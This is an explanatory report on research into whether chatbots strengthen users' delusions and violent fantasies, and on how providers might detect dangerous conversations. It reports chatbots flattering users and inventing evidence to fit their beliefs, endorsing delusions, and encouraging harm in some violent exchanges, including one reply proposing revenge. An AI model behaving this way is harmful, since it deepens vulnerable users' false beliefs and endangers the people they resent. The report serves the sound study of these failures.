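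Others would permit or require referrals, but only above a high threshold. A framework from New York University's Center on Tech Policy, summarised in the Social Science Research Council's *Between 998 and 911*, would have people review each case and refer only credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence. Companies could use discretion in less clear cases and would have no general duty to monitor. But OpenAI applied a similar threshold in June 2025 and decided not to call the police. It later told Canadian ministers that its new protocols would have led to a report. Supporters of a high threshold must either accept that it will sometimes miss an attacker or define "imminent" more loosely.

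EFF wants companies to hold less data that police can reach, tell users about legal demands before complying, and resist bulk requests in court. Deleting old chats is the most reliable protection against later misuse, because a company can't hand over records it no longer has. But deletion would also hurt victims. Doe needs her former boyfriend's logs to prove her case, and the Tumbler Ridge families could not have quoted the conversations if OpenAI had erased them. A company could delete ordinary chats quickly and keep for several years any that a reviewer judged dangerous or a victim complained about.

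The gentlest alternative is to offer help inside the chat. The New York University framework suggests 988, the American crisis line, for people whose violent thoughts are part of a personal crisis. This exposes nobody to the police and might reach someone who would never call a therapist. But the Tumbler Ridge case suggests it may not be enough on its own, since OpenAI says ChatGPT often urged the attacker to seek professional help. If the plaintiffs are right that it also kept writing massacre scenes for her, the advice would have been easy to ignore. A better design would stop the violent story when it offers help, and let the user reach a person without leaving the conversation.

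## Does the chatbot strengthen the fantasy?

The four views depend in different ways on how a chatbot's replies affect the user. A design-defect claim over Suzanne Adams's death fails if her son would have killed her whatever ChatGPT had written. The claim that OpenAI should have called the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker could hold even if ChatGPT's replies had no effect on the attacker, because a user's messages can reveal a danger that the chatbot didn't cause. Critics of monitoring assume that confiding in a chatbot sometimes does people good.

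A chatbot might amplify a fantasy, so that the user returns to it more often, believes it more firmly or comes closer to acting on it. It might only record the fantasy, as a notebook would, while an illness or a grievance runs its course. Or it might calm the user by letting him talk or giving him reasons to doubt the fantasy. The effect could differ between people, or in one person from week to week, but the three possibilities lead to different predictions. For example, if a chatbot only records the fantasy, replacing its agreeable replies with sceptical ones would change the user's later thoughts very little.

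### Why agreement persuades

Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that his brother is stealing from him. He tells a chatbot, which agrees that it looks suspicious. How far this should move him depends on how much more often the chatbot agrees with true suspicions than with false ones:

new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if he is right ÷ chance of agreement if he is wrong)

If he assumes that the chatbot agrees with 80% of true suspicions and 40% of false ones, each agreeing reply doubles his odds that the suspicion is true. The odds start at 1 to 9 and reach 32 to 9 after five such replies. His confidence rises from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47%, 64% and then 78%, although he has learned nothing new about his brother.

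His assumption is wrong. If the chatbot would have agreed either way, its agreement is no evidence, and he should still be at 10%. If it agrees with 95% of true suspicions and 85% of false ones, five agreeing replies should take him to only about 16%. Even that is too high, because each reply becomes part of the input for the next, so the five replies are closer to one piece of evidence repeated than to five separate pieces. Disagreement would be much more informative. With the same figures, one disagreeing reply should take him from 10% to below 4%. Doe's former boyfriend seems to have trusted the praise that came after months of pressing and not the criticism that came first.

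*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) formally models such conversations. The simulated user updates her confidence by the rule above and makes no arithmetic errors. Each round has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question. She chooses it at random in proportion to her confidence, so if she is 70% sure of something, she asserts it seven times in ten.
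2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. It reports one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random and reports truthfully, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent it.
4. She updates her confidence, believing the chatbot to be impartial, and the next round begins.

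The user started out 50% sure of the falsehood. For each level of sycophancy, the team ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted how often she became at least 99% sure of it. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened half the time with one that was always sycophantic. Even sycophancy in one reply in ten raised the rate significantly. The team cites measured sycophancy rates of 50–70% for several leading models.

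The simulation adds a feedback loop to the example of the two brothers. The user's opinion determines the evidence she gets, and that evidence shapes the opinion she states next. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of her opinion, misled her less often at every level.

Chandra and colleagues also tested two remedies on their simulated user. Stopping the chatbot from saying anything false reduced the spirals but did not end them, because it could still select true facts that supported her view. Warning her that the chatbot might be sycophantic helped a great deal, though a moderately sycophantic chatbot still misled some users. Once warned, she was deceived more often by a sycophantic chatbot that stuck to true statements than by one that could make things up, probably because selective truth is harder to detect. This gives some support to Doe's claim that OpenAI should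 have warned people, though real users may not respond like the simulated one. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, two men whose spirals were reported in the news, came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them and carried on anyway.

The simulated user learns about the world only from the chatbot, with no friend to ask or bank statement to check, so the rates do not carry over to real life. Flattery also reinforces whatever she is already inclined to say, and half of the constantly flattered users became confident of the truth. By the same logic, a man who saw a 10% chance that his brother was guilty, and voiced that suspicion only one time in ten, would mostly hear that his brother was innocent. The loop is more dangerous for someone who keeps typing a suspicion he only half believes, as people with a grievance often do. Because it concerns beliefs, which can be true or false, it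 fits Soelberg's idea that his mother was poisoning him much better than it fits an imagined school shooting.

### Amplifier or trigger

The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues analysed 20 media reports of people who became delusional while using chatbots (*The Lancet Psychiatry*, March 2026). *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) summarises the recurring themes as spiritual awakening, sentient AI and romantic attachment. The users tended to start with ordinary tasks, drift away from shared reality and finally change their behaviour. *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract based on about 15 cases, concludes that chatbots reinforce delusions but that there is no evidence so far that they cause new schizophrenia. It adds that chatbots may also help some vulnerable people cope. Journalists rarely write about those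 people, so a collection of news stories can't show which effect is more common.

Augustin and colleagues distinguish chatbots that worsen existing symptoms from those that bring on new ones in a healthy person. Chail had homicidal thoughts and Soelberg had a history of suicide attempts, so their cases could only be examples of worsening. In the first published clinical case of psychosis that began during chatbot use, the patient relapsed after going back to the chatbot. This would be stronger evidence of a trigger if the patient had not also stopped taking antipsychotic medication, which could explain the relapse by itself.

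*AI psychosis is not a new threat* (Carlbring and Andersson, 2025) defends the view that chatbots merely record users' fantasies, pointing out that people with psychosis have long built books, films, music and new technology into their delusions. If radio had not existed, a man who thinks the radio is talking about him would probably have built his delusion around something else. But Carlbring and Andersson accept that a chatbot's excessive agreement may reinforce psychotic thinking.

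Soelberg's conversations show how a chatbot differs from radio. According to Augustin and colleagues, who draw on press reports, he asked ChatGPT to check a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. It replied that it agreed completely and claimed to find references to his mother, an ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. His request shows that he already suspected hidden messages, but the chatbot supplied the details. A film could have given him the general idea of a conspiracy, but it could not have linked his mother to it.

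Most of the literature on this question is still theoretical. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI-related psychosis. Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on invented cases. *Playing with the dials of belief* calls such delusions "presumably infrequent" and notes that no epidemiological study has counted them.

### What the chat logs contain

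The best evidence about real conversations comes from the chat logs of 19 people, analyzed in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited the participants through a support group, journalists and a public survey. Each participant had reported psychological harm from a chatbot or had a relative who reported it, and every log in the final sample contained signs of delusion. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o, but do not always include everything a person wrote to a chatbot.

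The team drew up 28 categories of message, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient or a user expressing violent thoughts, and had a language model apply them to every message. Its labels agreed moderately well with those of human raters. Because violent and suicidal messages were rare and sensitive, two researchers read every one the model flagged and confirmed 82 of the 133 labelled as violent thoughts and 69 of the 81 labelled as suicidal.

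| The chatbot's response | After violent thoughts | After suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 59.6% | 66.2% |
| Discouraged harm | 16.7% | 56.4% |
| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 33.3% | 9.9% |

A single response can count in more than one row. The paper's introduction reports that chatbots encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases, but a passage in its results gives 17%. The lower figure may be a mistake, because it almost exactly matches the share of cases in which chatbots discouraged such thoughts. Until the team corrects one of the figures, either could be right. Either way, the chatbots discouraged violence far less often than they discouraged suicide. Providers may have put more work into responses about suicide, which had already brought them lawsuits and public criticism.

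In one exchange, a man believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her at his side. The reply delays the violence, which someone might defend as playing for time, but it leaves the man with every reason he had for attacking, because it treats the girlfriend as having been alive, the company as her killer and retribution as justified.

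The sample of 82 messages is small, and one person could have written many of them. The people in the sample also came forward because something had gone wrong, so the percentages do not describe what happens when an average user types something violent. Still, the logs show that widely used chatbots encouraged real people who said they wanted to hurt others, and did so more than once or twice.

It is harder to tell from the logs whether the encouragement changed anyone. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) examined this statistically in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, using 390,447 messages from 19 users. They labelled each message as endorsing a delusion or not, then estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds that later ones would be delusional too. In their model, this effect fades with each turn, and the effects of several delusional messages in quick succession add up. A version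 of the model in which user and chatbot influence each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot has no influence on the user.

The user's influence on the chatbot was strong but brief, and half of it faded within about half a turn. The chatbot's influence on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer, and on average it raised the odds of a delusional message from the user by nearly half. The largest effect was the chatbot's influence on itself. Its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would be delusional. This fits how chatbots work, since earlier replies become part of the input for later ones, and it strengthens the case for the proposal to start a fresh conversation as a safer design. It also suggests that sycophancy may not be the whole explanation. A chatbot may keep endorsing a delusion partly because its replies tend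 to stay consistent with what it has already written, even when the user has said nothing delusional for several turns.

The result is evidence, but not proof, against the idea that chatbots only record. Mehta and colleagues tested whether the chatbot's messages help predict the user's later ones, and one thing can predict another without causing it. Their yes-or-no labels also leave out how intense a message was. Suppose a user writes one mildly delusional message and one wildly delusional one, and the chatbot goes along only with the wild one. The chatbot's reply would then predict more delusion from the user only because it came when he was already more delusional. A randomised experiment would settle the matter, but the team considered it unethical to draw people into delusions on purpose.

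Both papers describe conversations that began as role-play or storytelling and turned into sincere belief. One participant started by generating stories with a chatbot and became convinced that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. So a user who begins with fiction may not always remember that it is fiction, though these cases do not show that violent stories turn into violent plans.

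### Newer chatbots in the same conversations

Most of these conversations were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since removed from ChatGPT. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested whether later models would have replied better. They selected 589 stretches of conversation from 18 of the users, each up to 20 messages long. For each user message, they gave the later model the real conversation up to that point and had another model judge its reply. They left these replies out of subsequent tests, which continued from the original transcript.

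| Source of the replies | Delusional replies | Replies facilitating harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 86.2% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.20, without extended reasoning | 70.0% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | under 1% |

Every model did better than the original transcripts, but that comparison overstates the improvement because the researchers had picked these stretches for their bad replies. GPT-4o itself did much better when it was rerun on the same messages. The fall from GPT-4o's 50.3% to GPT-5.4's 15.6% is a fairer measure of OpenAI's progress, and it is still large. GPT-5.4 also discouraged violence or self-harm in 63.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 25% in the original transcripts. But progress was not steady. The older GPT-4 Turbo endorsed delusions less often than GPT-4o did, and one small Qwen model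 discouraged harm in only 5% of replies.

Longer conversations made the replies worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages before the usual stretch of conversation, the share of replies to suicidal messages that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. GPT-5.4 also discouraged violence less often as the history grew. A provider that tests its chatbot only on short conversations will therefore overestimate how safely it replies to someone who has been writing for months, as Soelberg had.

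The replay method could make a new model look better or worse than it is. A real user might have written something different after reading the new model's reply, but the transcript continues as if he had read the old one. A model that would have calmed him in the second message must still respond to his furious tenth, and a model whose reply would have made him worse is not penalized for it.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by simulating the user as well. A language model played people with one of five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis, mania or depression, and one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or getting permission for something risky. For each of the 30 combinations, it had three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine chatbots, making 810 conversations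 in all. Another model scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (not concerning) to 10 (clearly harmful). Its scores agreed with those of individual clinicians slightly better than the clinicians agreed with one another.

The simulated users with psychosis and mania drew the most concerning replies, and psychologically healthy ones drew far fewer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, while Grok 4 had the highest. Anthropic's models had played the user and the judge, so the researchers tested Claude again with an OpenAI model in both roles. Claude's score rose to 1.9 but was still the lowest. Newer versions generally behaved better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

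Scores also rose as conversations went on, most steeply for psychosis and mania. Some of that rise comes from the method, because the simulated user tried to provoke a failure and stopped once it had one, so many conversations end on their worst reply. The team argues that replies which would help most people, such as warm validation, can reinforce what makes a vulnerable person ill. That is a plausible account of Soelberg's conversations. But none of the five vulnerabilities was a grudge against a particular person, so the audit provides little evidence of how the same chatbots would respond to a man who hates his former boss and is otherwise well.

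### Experiments on everyday quarrels

The only large randomised experiments on this question are about grudges. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all by posters the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of those cases.

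The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read either a reply that took their side or one that said they were at fault. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not.

| Experiment | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
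|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral style | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled human or AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The figures compare people who got sycophantic replies with people who got non-sycophantic ones. The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they knew facts that a short exchange could not override. Neither a warm tone nor telling participants that the reply came from an AI changed either outcome. The finding about tone weakens the case for making chatbots colder, at least as a remedy for this problem. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better and trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, which gives its provider a commercial reason not to change it.

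The earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), suggests how the effect might work. The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person less often and was less likely to raise that person's point of view. A user who discusses a quarrel for an hour without hearing the other side may leave more sure of himself, even if the chatbot said nothing harsh about anyone. In Doe's case, the reports did discuss her at length, but only as her former boyfriend described her.

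These experiments did not include a group that received no advice, so the gap between the two groups could mean that sycophantic replies made people more stubborn, that critical replies made them more willing to apologise, or both. This uncertainty hardly matters for a design-defect claim, which also compares one chatbot with a safer one, but it matters more to a psychologist who wants to know whether the user would have been better off without a chatbot.

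The outcomes were also mild. The researchers chose low-stakes conflicts and measured what people said they were willing to do straight after the conversation. Being less willing to apologise to a flatmate is very different from wanting to hurt her. Still, the participants were ordinary adults, and the effect held after the researchers allowed for differences in personality and attitudes to AI, so vulnerability to flattery is apparently not confined to people who are ill.

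### Venting and rehearsal

In a 2002 experiment with 600 students, the psychologist Brad Bushman tested the common belief that acting out anger in fantasy relieves it. If that belief is right, a chatbot that writes revenge scenes on request would help users release their anger safely. Each student wrote an essay and got back an insulting evaluation, supposedly from another student. Some then hit a punching bag while thinking about that person, others hit it while thinking about getting fit, and a control group sat quietly for two minutes. Afterwards, all of them could blast the supposed critic with loud noise during a game.

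The students who had thought about their critic were the angriest and gave the most aggressive blasts, followed by those who had thought about fitness. Those who had done nothing were the least aggressive. Both punching groups got the same exercise, so the difference in anger between them came from what they thought about.

A user who asks a chatbot for one more scene in which his ex-girlfriend begs for mercy resembles the first group, because he is going over an injury and imagining hurting a real person. On this evidence, the scene is more likely to keep his anger alive than to relieve it. A novelist who is thinking about pacing while writing an equally violent scene about an invented character is closer to the students who thought about fitness. The comparison is loose, because hitting a bag is physical and lasts a couple of minutes, while writing can go on for months and may eventually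 bore the writer. The revenge in the laboratory was also very mild, only a blast of noise.

Going over a grievance does not always make people angrier. In experiments that Dominik Mischkowski, Ethan Kross and Bushman published in 2012, people whom a researcher had just provoked were less aggressive if they replayed the scene as a distant observer than if they relived it through their own eyes. A chatbot could invite the user to relive the scene ("Tell me what you'd do to him") or to step back from it ("How would it have looked to someone across the room?").

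Clinicians make a similar distinction. Moore and colleagues, who include a psychiatrist, note that talking about thoughts of harming others can help patients, whereas indulging the fantasy in detail may do no good or make things worse. Making chatbots refuse every mention of violence would therefore prevent useful conversations as well as harmful ones. The Tumbler Ridge complaints, if accurate, describe mostly harmful conversations. Dozens of shootings were written out in full, and there is no sign that anyone asked the young woman what she was angry about.

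### Replies that calm or correct

Chatbots can weaken false beliefs as well as strengthen them. In a study that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in *Science* in 2024, about 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. A version of GPT-4 then argued against those reasons over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was still there two months later. The arguments probably worked because the chatbot could respond to each person's own reasoning, the same ability that made ChatGPT's reading of Soelberg's receipt so harmful.

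However, the participants had agreed to a discussion, and the researchers had instructed the model to disagree with them. Few people who are sure that a relative is poisoning them would ask a chatbot to disagree, and a persecutory delusion is much harder to change than an opinion about the moon landing. Freeman, Isham and Waite, who study severe paranoia, write that directly challenging such beliefs seldom changes them. They recommend building up a second belief, that the person is safe enough now, until it outweighs the first.

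Flatly contradicting a deluded user may achieve little and might send him to a more agreeable chatbot, which is a problem for the proposal by Doe's lawyers that ChatGPT should simply reject false premises. Clinicians recommend an alternative that also avoids agreeing with the delusion. A chatbot could decline to confirm that the mother is a poisoner, take the man's fear seriously, and ask what would help him feel safe tonight. Nobody has yet tested whether a chatbot that replied like this for months would do better than one that contradicted him. Mehta and colleagues modelled only the chatbots' endorsements of delusions and left refusals and corrections for future work.

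Evidence that chatbots improve mental health in general is a little stronger. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a purpose-built therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders in American adults, compared with people on a waiting list. The trial did not treat anger, and a waiting list is a weak comparison. The audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues is also hopeful, since in some conversations the chatbot's replies grew worse and then recovered, and intervening early in an escalation reduced the later risk.

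### From beliefs to violence

None of this research measured violence. The people who donated their chat logs felt that a chatbot had harmed them, so anyone a chatbot had talked out of an attack had no reason to take part. The audit simulated users with language models, which can imitate a person becoming more certain of a grievance but can't commit violence. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned real people to chatbots, but they could hardly have justified assigning a flattering one to men who were planning to attack their wives.

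Even without the ethical problem, such a trial would have to be enormous. Suppose that one in 100,000 angry users attacks someone in a given year, and that a sycophantic chatbot doubles the risk. With 10,000 people in each group, the researchers would expect 0.1 attacks in one group and 0.2 in the other over a year, so they would most likely see none. They would need a million people in each group to expect ten attacks in one and twenty in the other. These rates are invented, but any realistic ones would lead to the same difficulty. Any experiment that a university could run might therefore miss a doubled risk, even if the increase killed people every year.

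Providers could get closer to an answer by studying changes they have already made. OpenAI could compare how often the same ChatGPT users wrote about hurting a particular person before and after it withdrew the April 2025 update, and again before and after it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The comparison would measure violent ideation, not violence, and some users might have taken their grievance to another company's chatbot, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker said she would. But it would cover millions of users, rather than only people who volunteered because they had a bad experience, and OpenAI could publish the totals without releasing anyone's messages.

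## Can a dangerous conversation be told from a fantasy?

To count how often users write about hurting a particular person, a provider would have to find those messages among billions of others and distinguish threats from jokes, fiction and venting. Much of what the plaintiffs want from OpenAI, apart from a less agreeable model, depends on the same ability.

Detection usually runs in stages. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that look for warning signs in what users write and do, trained staff who read the flagged conversations in context, and a deeper investigation of the most serious cases. Each stage passes on only some cases, so staff may never see a dangerous user whom the software misses.

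### Scoring one message

A classifier converts a message into numbers that represent its wording and meaning, then uses them to compute a score, say between 0 and 1, for how closely the message resembles the violent examples in its training data. The provider sets a threshold, and messages that score at or above it are flagged. For example, "I'll kill my brother, he ate my leftovers again" might score 0.35, and "I know when my brother gets home and I'm done waiting" might score 0.30. A threshold of 0.4 would miss both messages. Any threshold low enough to catch the second, which is more worrying, would also catch the joke, because the joke's more violent words give it a higher score.

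Detecting unsafe conversations involves a trade-off between precision, the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe, and recall, the share of unsafe conversations that the system flags. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) acknowledges that the company has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall.

A classifier also depends on what its makers count as harmful. In one set-up in *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a model must label a prompt harmful if it tries to create violent content, and must answer in one word. Under that rule, a request for a murder scene is harmful whoever makes it, so a classifier could follow the rule perfectly and still be unable to tell a novelist from an attacker. In another set-up, the model first describes in a sentence what the user is trying to achieve, then gives a label. This is closer to what a provider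 needs, but a single prompt often contains too little evidence for anyone to do more than guess at the user's intent.

Some dangerous messages contain no violent language. The accused Florida State gunman asked when the student union was busiest, and Soelberg asked about a takeaway receipt. A classifier that flagged messages like these would also flag a large share of ordinary messages.

### Following a conversation and an account

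A series of messages can reveal what one message doesn't. In this invented example, the user moves towards violence over six weeks.

| Week | What the user writes | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Write a story where a man gets even with the boss who sacked him." | Nothing yet, since many people might ask for this |
| 3 | "Make the boss a woman called Karen who drives a grey Volvo." | The target has narrowed to someone who sounds real |
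| 5 | "Forget the story. When do offices like hers empty out?" | The user has moved from fiction to logistics |
| 6 | "I've got what I need now. It has to be before the 14th." | The user mentions access to means and a date |

Few reviewers would worry about the request in week 1, and the question in week 5 would be harmless from someone else, but their order makes them alarming.

Software has to combine the scores of individual messages, and the simplest methods work badly. Suppose a crime novelist sends 200 messages that each score 0.6, while a man fixated on his former boss sends six that each score 0.3. If the provider uses the highest score, the novelist looks twice as dangerous. If it adds the scores, she looks more than sixty times as dangerous, with 120 points against 1.8. A better system would look for a change in the conversation's direction, for instance by having a language model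 read the whole conversation or a summary of it.

Showing a model the earlier messages can also bias it. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) describes simulations based on real cases, including homicides, in which a model rated how chatbots replied to scripted users. The researchers hid the earlier turns from the rating model because seeing them might have biased its rating of the current one. Instead, they gave it a description of the user's situation, including the expected outcome. A provider can't describe the outcome because it doesn't know how the conversation will end. It has to show its detector the history and accept that, once a user looks suspicious, his innocent questions may look suspicious too.

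OpenAI has built something like this for ChatGPT's own replies. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short notes about earlier warning signs. A model writes them in rare, high-risk situations, and ChatGPT can use them in later chats for a limited time. In tests about harm to others, OpenAI's updates improved the rate of safe responses by 16% within one long conversation and by 52% across several. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates. If the 52% is a relative increase, it could mean a rise from 40% to 61% or from 10% to 15%. The tests measured only whether ChatGPT replied safely, so they don't show whether it was suspicious of the right people. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes, and a mistaken note could affect how ChatGPT treats a harmless user in later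 chats.

Repeated violent chats can count as a warning sign about a whole account. ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). This rule seems well suited to a user who returns to the same massacre dozens of times, but it could also lock out a horror writer who is repeatedly revising a violent story.

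Tracking an account does nothing about a user who opens another one, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did, or who asks his practical questions on a different company's chatbot. A system that looks for a gradual narrowing would also do badly when the change is sudden, as when the context switches or a man makes up his mind in an afternoon. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a set of test dialogues about pictures, distinguishes conversations in which a switch of context creates the risk from those that escalate.

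### What reviewers can judge

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a small team that reviews the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others. Under criteria OpenAI published in April 2026, reviewers can find an imminent and credible risk even if the user has not named the target, means and timing. This is sensible because few people would spell out all three, but it means reviewers have to infer more.

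OpenAI has published nothing on how often its reviewers agree with one another about violence. The nearest figure it reports is for the clinicians who helped improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, who agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Two people answering at random would agree half the time, so this is only moderate agreement. The clinicians were also specialists assessing a text in front of them, and judging what a stranger intends to do is probably harder.

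Reviewers need the chatbot's side of the conversation as well as the user's. In Brazil, police arrested a farmer who had allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. He denies guilt. His lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. The objection is a good one whatever the truth of that case, because "Then I go into the house" can read as a plan on its own but as part of a story if the chatbot has just asked what the character does next.

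A warning can also fail to reach anyone after software and reviewers have identified a risk. OpenAI promises to notify parents when its system and reviewers find signs of acute distress in a teenager's chats, but a report found that these safeguards had failed to alert parents to suicide risks (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*).

### The case of Gilberto Valle

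American judges had to separate fantasy from intent in the case of Gilberto Valle, a New York City police officer. At night he told strangers on a fetish website how he would kidnap, rape, kill and eat women he knew, including his wife. In September 2012 his wife found the messages using monitoring software, moved out with their baby and went to the federal authorities. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, wrote in *United States v. Gilberto Valle* (2015) that there was no evidence he had ever been violent or had threatened anyone.

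Valle had written to 24 people. Eight to ten agents and at least two prosecutors sorted the conversations and decided that he had been role-playing with 21 of them and planning real kidnappings with the other three. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to kidnap. The trial judge overturned the verdict, and the appeals court upheld the judge's decision by two votes to one.

The lead agent had testified that the "real" chats contained names, photographs and dates, and that the people in them said they were serious. A system for reading chat logs would look for much the same signs. But the judges found them in the "fantasy" chats too. Valle had sent those correspondents photographs of real women, agreed dates and prices with them, and claimed to have watched the women's movements. One evening he discussed kidnapping a woman in a "real" chat, and an hour later he discussed kidnapping the same woman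 in a "fantasy" chat with someone else. The court found "no material difference" between the two groups.

Other details pointed to fantasy. Valle had supposedly agreed to kidnap three women on the same day, one in Manhattan, one in Ohio and one in India or Pakistan. When the dates came, nothing happened and the talk moved on to someone else. He claimed to own equipment and a remote house that did not exist, and he never learned his correspondents' real names. When one of them asked for a woman's address, Valle said he wasn't sure of it, though he had asked her for it months earlier. According to CounselStack's *United States v. Valle*, his profile on the site stated that "no matter what I say, it is all fantasy", although a real kidnapper could have written the same.

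Judge Straub, who dissented, thought one of the plots was different. Valle had written a planning document about a college friend, told his correspondent that the kidnapping was an "absolute truth", and searched online for ways to carry it out. He then travelled to Maryland and had lunch with her. Straub argued that a jury could reasonably see this as preparation. The majority noted that Valle had brought his wife and baby to the lunch, and that he usually tried to see the friend when he was in the area.

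One of Valle's three "real" correspondents, Michael Vanhise, went to prison over a separate plot with two other men to kidnap members of his own family. He compared himself to Valle on appeal, but the Second Circuit upheld his conviction in *United States v. Vanhise* (2020). Vanhise had met one of the men in person, used his real name, told the others true things about his life, and written to someone else that he wanted "reality". One of the other men had crossed state lines to meet him and look at possible locations for the crime, according to the court opinion published by FindLaw. Vanhise's chats with Valle looked the same as Valle's role-play with other people, but a jury found that Vanhise was plotting a real kidnapping elsewhere. Much of what distinguished him from Valle had happened offline, where a chatbot's provider would not see it.

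The case weakens the idea that a user who names a real woman in a chat is doing more than fantasising, because Valle had discussed up to a hundred real women. A name is still a reason to look more closely, and a provider can act on less evidence than a criminal court, which needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Second Circuit also said that fantasies of violence against women reflect a culture of exploitation and contribute to it. Valle's wife had good reason to leave him whether or not he meant to act on his fantasies.

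Valle was trying to excite other people, which gave him a reason to invent surveillance and equipment. Someone who asks a chatbot a practical question has nobody to impress, so the question may be better evidence of what they want to know, although novelists also ask practical questions.

### What attackers reveal beforehand

Threat assessors call it leakage when someone tells a third party that he intends to harm a target. In *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021) used public records to study 170 people who carried out mass shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019, and found that 79 (46.5%) had leaked their intent. Earlier studies that they summarise, most with smaller samples, found higher rates.

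| Attackers or attacks studied | What the study found |
|---|---|
| 15 deadliest shootings, 1998–2018 | 87% of attackers leaked violent thoughts or intent |
| 37 school shootings | In 81%, at least one other person knew beforehand |
| 30 adult mass murderers | 67% leaked in some form |
| 34 adolescent mass murderers | 58% made threatening statements |
| 115 public mass shooters, 1990–2014 | 58% leaked |
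| 170 mass shooters, 1966–2019 | 46.5% leaked |

The studies define leakage differently, which partly explains why their figures vary. School shooters were the most likely to leak. In Peterson and colleagues' data, 12 of the 13 who attacked a primary or secondary school had done so, mostly to a friend, girlfriend or acquaintance. Of all 79 shooters who leaked, only 35 threatened a shooting specifically, while the rest spoke of violence in general. A provider that waits for a specific plan would miss many people who give a warning.

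Technology companies could not have seen most of these warnings. Of the 79 attackers, 52 spoke to someone in person and only 10 gave warning online. The data end in 2019, three years before ChatGPT's launch, and some people may now tell a chatbot what they would hide from a friend. *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide* uses the broader term "leaking" for any behaviour that reveals a preoccupation with violence, but only if people who might disapprove could notice it in time to intervene. A private chat with an agreeable chatbot does not count unless someone at the company reads it.

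Attackers whose crimes involved psychosis leaked their plans less often. In Peterson and colleagues' data, 17 of 51 did so, compared with 62 of the other 119. If the same is true of chatbot users, deluded people like Soelberg, whose beliefs a chatbot seems most able to strengthen, may also be the hardest to detect by looking for threats.

All of these studies start with people who attacked, so they can't show how many others said similar things and hurt nobody. *Towards a Functional Account of Mass-Shooting* points out that many people show the warning patterns, but only a tiny fraction of them commit a mass shooting. In the survey of American undergraduates mentioned earlier, 68% had thought about killing someone, so violent thoughts alone are nearly useless for identifying attackers.

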